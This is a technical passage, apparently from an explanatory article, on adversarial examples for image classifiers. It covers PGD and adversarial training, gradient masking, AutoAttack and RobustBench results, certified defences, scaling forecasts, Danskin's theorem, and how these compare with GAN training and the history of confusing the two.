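The formula for each update is x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇ₓL(x_t))), where Π is the reset in step 3, known as a projection. The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss. On CIFAR-10, a typical attack takes seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, so the attacker has room to reverse a pixel's direction if the gradient changes sign along the way.

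Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a network's loss has many local peaks and the attack might stop at a low one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack reached many different peaks, often far apart, but all of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment is reasonable evidence for this, but isolated higher peaks could exist, and attackers can also use methods that don't rely only on gradients.

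### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues then used PGD to define what a robust classifier should achieve. If θ stands for the weights, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the most damaging perturbation for each image separately. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the average of these worst losses low. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940. If the worst loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change its label, whatever method the attacker uses.

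For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so the worst-case loss on an image of the positive class is

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − s))

In the example with 10,000 inputs, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13, and the worst-case loss is log(1 + e³), about 3.05. Training on the worst case shrinks any weight that lets the attacker lower the correct score by more than the weight adds to it.

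A deep network has no such formula, so training approximates the inner problem with PGD. For each batch of images, the software runs the attack with the weights held fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and updates the weights one step to lower that loss. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't quite smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

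The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks against attacks of increasing strength. The attacker has full access to the weights.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training (40 steps for MNIST, 7 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps and 20 restarts for MNIST, 20 steps for CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

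FGSM alone cut an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% on ordinary digits to 6.4%, so the gain from the defense was very large. The result on CIFAR-10 was much weaker, with the defended network classifying fewer than half the attacked images correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary images was also about eight points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with normal training.

Two other findings explain a good deal of later work. First, robustness needs a larger network. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images from one another, but a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against PGD, it gave every image the same label, although it had learned the task normally without the attack. Second, training on FGSM with a large budget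 gave no robustness against PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. The 17.9% error rate from 2014 is therefore probably a poor guide to how that network would have fared against a stronger attack.

### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. Before 2014 the usual guess was that they were too non-linear and behaved erratically in the gaps between training examples. But simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, and designers build modern networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. With enough inputs, many tiny changes that all push the output the same way are enough to change the classification. Linearity would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, if both have learned roughly the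 same linear function.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption behind this. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Their method finds every boundary between regions along a straight line, and they applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, whereas a strict reading of the linear explanation predicts that both ends lie in the same one. It also crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. The median ratio was 1.36 for normally trained networks on one of their datasets, although there was no excess for about a quarter of images.

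The slopes in the different regions also varied too much for the linear explanation to hold. On average, the gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the same change in input crossed up to five times fewer regions in adversarially trained networks, so the more robust networks were more linear.

This is strong evidence that the straight-line approximation is poor over the distances an attack covers. It is weaker evidence against the argument that many small input changes can add up to a large change in output. A linear model is vulnerable because its slope is steep across thousands of inputs, and a perfectly straight function can still have a slope too shallow to attack. This is compatible with the finding that robust networks are more linear.

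Neither account explains why a network should have a steep slope in those directions. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, and a small perturbation can reverse some of these patterns. On this view, an adversarial perturbation adds real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people don't notice.

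In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas et al. perturbed each training image until a normal network assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set is wrong, so a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where it did much better than chance. It must have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations, since nothing else in the images labelled "cat" had to do with cats.

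The experiment shows that some perturbations, though not necessarily all, carry information that is useful on normal images. It also suggests why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns, and why robustness reduces accuracy, since a robust network has to do without some patterns that help. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues, based on ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training, that the patterns a robust network still uses need not be the ones people use.

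### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so researchers have proposed many alternatives, including input filters, detectors, unusual network components and generative models that clean up an image before classification. A large share failed when others tested them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a single 2017 paper.

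The linear example can show a common cause, called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose a developer multiplies the classifier's score by 100. An image with a score of 2 now has a score of 200, and its probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is (p − 1) times the weights times 100, which is now zero for every pixel. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and PGD also fails unless its random start lands where the gradient is not zero. The developer measures the same accuracy under attack as without it. But the classifier is no more robust, because multiplying by 100 doesn't change the sign of any score. The old perturbation still flips the label, with a score of −300 instead of −3.

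Real defences hide gradients in less obvious ways, such as using components whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly, or changing the input randomly so that each gradient is noisy. An attacker can get round all of these by taking the gradient of the raw score instead of the loss, replacing a jumpy component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or crafting the perturbation on a similar undefended network and using it against the defended one.

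Other defences looked good because they were tested against weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues point to earlier work that tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could get 70% of them right.

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same if a developer multiplies all the scores by 100. The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help, so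 it needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers.

AutoAttack removed the weakest evaluations, but a fixed test can't anticipate every defence. An adaptive attack, which a tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence, can find more. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained for each model. Some of its CIFAR-10 entries, with a budget of 8/255, show how much the tests matter:

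| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation, which shapes the network's input gradients | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| The 2017 adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| An added component based on differential equations | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
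| MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Adversarial training has held up well. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under attack, and years of better attacks have lowered that by less than two points. MeanSparse has held up less well. Its developers added it to a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which scores 73.71% without it. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add 1.6 points. Under an adaptive attack that replaces MeanSparse's discontinuous step with a smooth approximation, the network does slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it.

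Defences that use randomness raise similar doubts. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) adds noise and a smoothing filter in front of adversarially trained networks. The filters improve accuracy by 6 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack, but by only 2 to 6 under a variant that uses more computation to average over the noise. Some of the benefit therefore appears to be real, but some appears to come from hiding the gradient from the attack. RobustBench restricts defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because they often hinder gradient attacks without making the model more robust. It exempts defences that come with a proof of robustness.

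### Certified defences

A model's accuracy under a given attack is always an upper limit on its accuracy against the strongest possible attack, because another attack might succeed where that one failed. A certified defence supplies a lower limit by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the label the model gives a particular image.

One approach is to track the range of values each part of the network can take. In the linear example, a budget of 0.01 puts the score between 2 − 5 and 2 + 5. That range includes negative scores, so there is no certificate. If training had shrunk the weights until an attack could move the score by at most 1.5, the range would be 0.5 to 3.5, and no attack within the budget could change the label. In a deep network, the software passes these ranges from layer to layer. They tend to become too wide to prove anything unless training keeps them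 narrow, and that constraint limits what the network can learn.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes one network of this kind. Its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true accuracy under attack lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unattacked images correctly, about half the rate of the leading models.

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave the standard analysis in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. Suppose that label comes up with probability p, where p is above ½. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

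R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. (The full version gives a larger radius when the second most common label is rare.)

The proof depends on how much the cloud of noisy copies around the original image overlaps with the cloud around the attacked image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud also moves by r, but most of it still covers the same region. Even if the network's mistakes lie in the worst possible places, the original label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p).

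With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could lower the label's probability to about 0.61, which is still a majority. The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can set in advance.

The method works for networks of any size because it only needs their outputs, but it requires many passes through the network for each image. More noise gives a larger radius but obscures details that the classifier needs. The radius is measured in Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 2.9/255 to every value. A certified label can also be wrong, since the certificate only guarantees that the label won't change.

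### Current accuracy

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists first. The figures for the other datasets come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model without attack |
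|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models both use MeanSparse, and their scores come from AutoAttack alone. An adaptive attack lowered MeanSparse's score on CIFAR-10, so these scores may be a little too high.

Researchers report better results with some newer or larger models. The developers of the noise and bilateral filters report a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack, but that lead is doubtful because the filters lose part of their advantage under the stronger variant. The gain on ImageNet looks more solid. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the earlier record, with a network of a billion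 weights and a dataset of about a billion images. To reduce the computation required, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished briefly with full-size images and three-step attacks. The network also resisted perturbations measured in other ways much better than earlier models did, although its training had not included them.

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the designs differ. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on unattacked images was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the models had no published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, so he used a closely related one. Leaving these models out barely changes the CIFAR-10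 and ImageNet results, but lowers the CIFAR-100 loss to 14 points. A developer who doesn't expect attacks could reasonably decide that these losses are too large.

### How far scale could go

The CIFAR-10 record came out of an attempt to explain why such a simple problem remained unsolved. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. CIFAR-10 itself has far too few training images for this, so they used diffusion models and similar generators to make more. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

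L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is what remains however large they get. The values of B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are, which they measured by FID, the score used to rate GANs.

The formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing but more images, scored 71.59%, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%. Increasing both computing and the number of images then produced the 73.71% network.

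The long-range forecast was bleaker, with accuracy under attack leveling off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The exact number is unreliable because it is tens of millions of times larger than the total used in all the experiments, a little over 10²² operations. The forecast also assumes the training methods and network designs of the time. Still, the slow progress on CIFAR-10 since then gives no reason to think it was too pessimistic.

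To find out what the missing 10% consisted of, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. On average, the people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but three colleagues are a very small sample, and the assumption favours the humans.

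They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human labellers made the same mistake. Within a budget of 8/255, an attack on a robust network can apparently turn a small, blurry horse into an image that people also mistake for another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

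## The two minimax problems compared

Here is the GAN objective above the objective of adversarial training:

min over G of max over D of { E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] }

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The two problems differ in most respects, but each has one player that minimises a quantity and another that maximises it. The developer usually keeps the minimiser, which is the generator in a GAN and the classifier in adversarial training.

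### Term by term

The maximiser in a GAN is a network, and the same weights apply to every image. In adversarial training the maximiser has no weights and picks a separate change δ for each labelled example, which is why the maximum sits inside the average in the second line and outside it in the first. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the maximum could be moved outside if the attacker instead chose a rule, δ(x, y), that assigns a change to every example. The worst-case loss would be the same as long as the rule could be any function.

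The budget has no counterpart in a GAN. An attacker may move an image only as far as ε allows, but a generator may output any image its network can produce. (The slope limit in a Wasserstein GAN restricts the critic's scores and leaves the images alone.)

The two problems also get their labels differently. The discriminator's labels require no annotation, because the developer knows which images came from the generator. In adversarial training, y is the class of the original image, and the developer assumes that it still applies after the change. This assumption is reasonable because the budget limits how far the image can change. In the paper on the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points.

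As formulated, the classifier moves second in a GAN and first in adversarial training, a difference that is easy to miss. V is the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed, so the classifier in a GAN is the maximiser and responds to a fixed generator. In adversarial training, the attacker responds to a fixed classifier. This order suits a security problem, since a real attacker can often study the finished model. In a GAN, letting the generator respond last leads to mode collapse.

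Finally, the discriminator helps train the generator by passing it gradients at every step. Franci and Grammatico (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks via stochastic Nash games*, note that the two networks can even be seen as cooperating, because they share information. By contrast, the attacker in adversarial training represents a person who will not cooperate and need not keep perturbations within ε.

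| | GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimiser controls | The generator's weights | The classifier's weights |
| Maximiser controls | The discriminator's weights | A separate change to each labelled example |
| Constraint | None on the generated images | Each change stays within ε |
| Opponent | Contrived, a part of the training method | A stand-in for a real attacker |
| Ideal end state | Generated and real data have the same distribution | No allowed change causes a wrong label |
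| Measure of success | FID or human ratings | Accuracy under strong attacks, or certified accuracy |
| Typical failure | Mode collapse, cycling | Robustness only to the attack used in training |

### Why one classifier ends up guessing

At the ideal end point of GAN training, generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, so even the best discriminator gives every image a probability of ½ of being real. Its average loss per image is then log 2, or about 0.693.

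If the perturbation budget is small enough, a slightly altered image of a horse still shows a horse, so a robust classifier can in principle label it correctly, and the ideal worst-case loss is close to zero. How close a developer can get to that ideal depends on the data and the size of the network, whereas the GAN's target of −log 4 is the same for any data.

If the attacker's budget is too large, the two problems can end at the same loss. Suppose two classes are equally common and the attacker can turn every image the same grey. The classifier then cannot tell the classes apart, so it does best by giving each a probability of ½. Its worst-case loss is log 2, which is also the discriminator's loss at the end of GAN training. This result is the aim of a GAN but a complete failure for a robust classifier.

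Both kinds of training can mislead a developer because neither can compute its inner maximum exactly, and a poor maximiser always makes the result look better than it is. When the generator produces heads 90% of the time, the game's value is −1.183 against the best discriminator. Against an untrained discriminator that outputs ½ for everything, the value is −1.386, the same as for a perfect generator. A discriminator stuck at ½ is therefore weak evidence on its own that the generator is good, which is one reason GAN researchers rely on outside measures such as FID. Similarly, a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

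### Danskin's theorem

The justification for treating the perturbation as fixed during each step of adversarial training is a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed δ. The theorem requires the set of allowed δ to be compact, which here means bounded and including its edges. The loss must also be smooth in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

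φ′(θ; h) = max over worst-case δ of h · ∇g(θ, δ)

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the original statement in nearly this form. If there is only one worst-case perturbation, the formula reduces to an ordinary gradient, the one that adversarial training uses. Near the current weights, φ is then almost the same as the loss at that one perturbation, so their slopes agree.

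The budget satisfies the compactness requirement, but deep networks fail the other conditions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so the loss has corners. PGD also finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues answered that training will almost never land exactly on a corner, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum within some smaller region. The second answer weakens the guarantee considerably, because the step is then guaranteed to make progress only against an attacker confined to that region.

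Other papers discuss these gaps. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the inner search is inexact, but reports that training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that non-smooth networks need a more general version of the theorem, which still requires an optimal perturbation. In its example, using the wrong point gives a gradient of zero and training stops. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version for approximate maxima, which helps with the inexact search but still assumes a smooth function.

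A more serious problem is that Mądry and colleagues' conclusion can fail even when every condition holds. They concluded that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which several perturbations tie for the worst case.

Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of an image, A and B, tie for the highest loss. Let the gradient with respect to the weights be (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. If the attack returns A, a training step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss at A falls by about 0.5, but the loss at B rises by about 0.1, so the attacker switches to B and the worst-case loss is higher than before. A smaller step also raises the worst-case loss, but by less. Changing the weights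 by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses.

The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concludes that the opposite step must lower it. That reasoning is valid for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |θ| = max(θ, −θ) does when θ moves away from zero.

Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties probably aren't, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks of almost equal height around each image. A near-tie causes the same problem if the step is large enough. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on a corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it made networks robust faster early in training and was more stable. But they report that ordinary PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling the signals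 between layers), and that current theory can't explain why. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mainly on how well it works, and the theorem explains less of that than people often suppose.

### Looking for an equilibrium

GAN theory uses a close relative of Danskin's theorem. To show that the generator's distribution converges to the real one, Goodfellow and colleagues differentiate the value of the game at the optimal discriminator, treating that discriminator as fixed. Their argument relies on V being convex in the distribution p_g, but training changes the generator's weights, and V is not convex in those. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves a similar result for the weights, again at an optimal discriminator, provided the relevant gradients exist.

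PGD can search a small box for a few dozen steps while the classifier's weights stay fixed, but a discriminator may have millions of weights and gets only one or a few updates before the generator is updated again. This is why researchers often describe GAN training as the search for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of settings at which neither player can do better by changing only its own setting.

In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the discriminator outputs ½ for everything, every generator gets the same value, −log 4, so even a generator that only produces heads cannot improve by changing. That pair is still not an equilibrium, because the discriminator could do better.

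An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to reach by gradient steps. Suppose one player chooses u to make the product uv small, and the other chooses v to make it large. The only equilibrium is u = v = 0. If they start at u = 1 and v = 0 and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral outwards, and after 100 steps their distance from the equilibrium grows from 1 to about 1.64. If they take turns, they circle it indefinitely. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the point before the trial step. After 100 such steps, the distance is about 0.61 and still shrinking.

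Franci and Grammatico state the conditions for a guarantee. Each player's weights must come from a compact, convex set, and each player's cost must be smooth and convex in its own weights. Then an equilibrium exists, though there may be more than one. For their training method to converge, the game must also be monotone. If F(w) lists the gradients of both players' costs at a joint setting w, this means that

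(F(w) − F(w′)) · (w − w′) ≥ 0

for every two settings w and w′. Roughly, when the joint setting moves, the gradients must not change in a way that pushes it further in the same direction. The game with u and v just passes, since the left-hand side is always zero. Plain gradient descent needs a stronger condition, which is why it failed there. Extragradient needs only monotonicity but computes the gradients twice per step. Franci and Grammatico's method computes them once and blends each position with earlier ones.

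Real GANs don't meet these conditions. In *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Franci and Grammatico, 2020), they say that the gradients of a GAN are rarely monotone. They also test a GAN with one weight per player. The real data always equal −2, the generator always outputs its weight g, and the discriminator is D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−dx)), with weight d. The value is

V = −log(1 + e^(2d)) − log(1 + e^(dg))

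and g = −2, d = 0 is an equilibrium. But the part of V that depends on g is concave in g, while the guarantee requires the minimiser's cost to be convex. Even the smallest GAN breaks the rule, and deep networks add many further bends of their own.

Adversarial training can also be studied as a search for an equilibrium, and it runs into similar difficulties. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) let the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple model of robust and fragile features. Their game has exactly one pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomised choices, and the classifier there is provably robust. The two fields differ less in how hard their games are than in how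 much of its optimisation one player can complete before the other moves.

### Moving away from the zero-sum form

Researchers in both fields have also found reasons to give the players different losses. In GANs the reason was practical, since the non-saturating loss gives a poor generator much stronger gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this loss keeps the same fixed point, but it loses the link to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

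(Different losses don't always make a different game. In one version that Franci and Grammatico describe, the generator's cost simply omits the term for real images. The generator can't affect that term anyway, so the equilibria are unchanged.)

In robust training, the reason was a mismatch between the loss and the goal. The defender cares about the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The game is zero-sum on that measure, but the error jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient. Developers replace it with the cross-entropy, the −log p loss from the spam filter, which is never lower than the error when suitably scaled. Making this upper bound small makes the error small, so it is a sensible target for the defender. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues argue that it is the wrong target for the attacker,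 since an upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

To put numbers on their example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. With the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one other class gets 0.09 and the remaining eight get 0.10 each. The classifier is very unsure but still right, and the loss is −log 0.11, or 2.21. With the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one other class gets 0.51. The classifier is wrong, but the loss is 0.71. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

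Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. This difference is positive exactly when the classifier errs. With probabilities as scores, it is −0.01 for the first perturbation and +0.02 for the second, so the attacker picks the second, which causes an error. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy on the perturbed input. Their algorithm, BETA, runs the attack once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. This takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet.

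They tested this mainly on robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls. The table shows two networks of the same design, each trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks and a budget of 8/255. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

| Training method | PGD, best point | PGD, end of training | APGD, best point | APGD, end of training |
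|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA training | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

BETA removes nearly all of the decline, but a developer who stops ordinary training at its best point gets the same robustness. Under the stronger attack, the decline was less than two points to begin with. These results support the diagnosis more than they support switching to BETA.

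As an attack, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks in only 30 steps. A targeted version of APGD, already part of AutoAttack, did as well or very slightly better with the same number of steps. Attack designers had evidently learned by trial that comparing scores works better than maximising the cross-entropy, and Robey and colleagues gave a reason.

The two fields are parallel, but they made opposite choices. GAN researchers gave up a theoretical result to get usable gradients, whereas Robey and colleagues gave up the zero-sum form to recover a guarantee. Their guarantee is also hard to rely on in practice, because it assumes that the attack finds the true maximum.

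### Whether either contains the other

Both are minimax problems, which has led some people to treat one as a special case of the other. One way to test this is to change adversarial training step by step until it looks like a GAN. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) goes some of the way. In place of a single worst perturbation it looks for a harmful distribution of perturbations, and in one version a neural network produces them from the image and some random noise. That network resembles a generator, and the two networks train against each other. (The set of possible distributions may not be compact, so Danskin's theorem may not apply, and the paper has to add assumptions of its own.)

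The result still isn't a GAN, because the attacking network learns to make small changes to labelled images and its objective doesn't reward it for matching the distribution of real data. The developer also keeps the classifier and has no further use for the attacking network.

GAN training also differs from adversarial training when viewed from the discriminator's side. The discriminator is a classifier that trains on inputs designed to fool it, as in adversarial training, but the generator has no perturbation budget and produces only one of the two classes. If the generator is optimal, the discriminator can only guess, which would be a failure for a defence.

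Only the general form, min over u of max over v of F(u, v), with any players and any constraints, includes both problems. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists GANs under this heading and puts methods that guard against the worst shift in the data in a separate class. Some tools carry over at this level, such as extragradient, which works on any smooth monotone game, whatever its players represent. Results that depend on a budget don't carry over to GANs, and the proof that a perfect generator matches the data doesn't show whether a classifier will withstand an attack.

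## How the two came to be confused

People were confusing GANs with adversarial examples within months of the first GAN paper. The June 2014 version doesn't discuss adversarial examples in its related work. For the conference version later that year, Goodfellow and colleagues added a passage noting that some people had confused GANs with "the related concept of adversarial examples".

### The 2014 disclaimer

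The passage doesn't identify who had confused the two. The conference's three reviewers probably hadn't, since none of their published reports mentions adversarial examples. One reviewer asked about predictability minimisation, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 technique in which two networks also compete. Another complained about the long review of earlier work, and Goodfellow and colleagues replied that many authors had written to ask for citations. One of these requests may have prompted the passage, but this is a guess.

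Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished adversarial examples from GANs by their purpose. Making an adversarial example changes a classifier's input directly and doesn't train a generative model. They described adversarial examples as primarily an analysis tool for showing that neural networks behave in strange ways.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished the two subjects as a training method and a way of studying classifiers. Their account doesn't mention an attacker, although most people would now separate the subjects by saying that one is about security. They also conceded that the two were connected. If a classifier can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person would look for, a generator's images might pass its discriminator without becoming more realistic. They thought GAN training could be inefficient for this reason.

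The paper's wording makes the confusion easier to understand. Just before the disclaimer, in a comparison with Schmidhuber's method, the paper describes the generator as looking for "an input that the other network does not know how to process". That phrase would also work fairly well as a definition of an adversarial example. The paper also shortens the method's name to "adversarial nets", leaving out "generative", the only word that tells a newcomer what the networks are for.

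The word "adversary" also refers to opposite roles in the two fields. In the GAN paper, the adversary is the discriminator, the network that opposes the generator. In research on attacks, the adversary is whoever tries to fool the classifier. The GAN paper's best-known analogy adds to the confusion because it compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, and most readers would call the counterfeiters the adversary.

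### "Adversarial training" gets two meanings

Much of the shared vocabulary goes back to Goodfellow. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he claims to have coined "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. He was then lead author of the GAN paper and of the December 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method, which called the defence "adversarial training".

Some passages in that second paper could also describe a GAN. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that one can see the defence as "learning to play an adversarial game". Yet the paper doesn't cite the GAN paper, although it cites several of Goodfellow's other papers.

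The omission is a little odd, because one of their experiments comes close to the subject. They tested whether generative training might protect a classifier, since a model that has learned to tell real data from fake might be confident only about real data. They used an older model of Goodfellow's, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which both models handwritten digits and classifies them. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits, but 97.5% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.25. They concluded that being generative is not enough on its own, and left open whether another kind of generative training might help. The missing citation is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Goodfellow seeing the two projects as separate.

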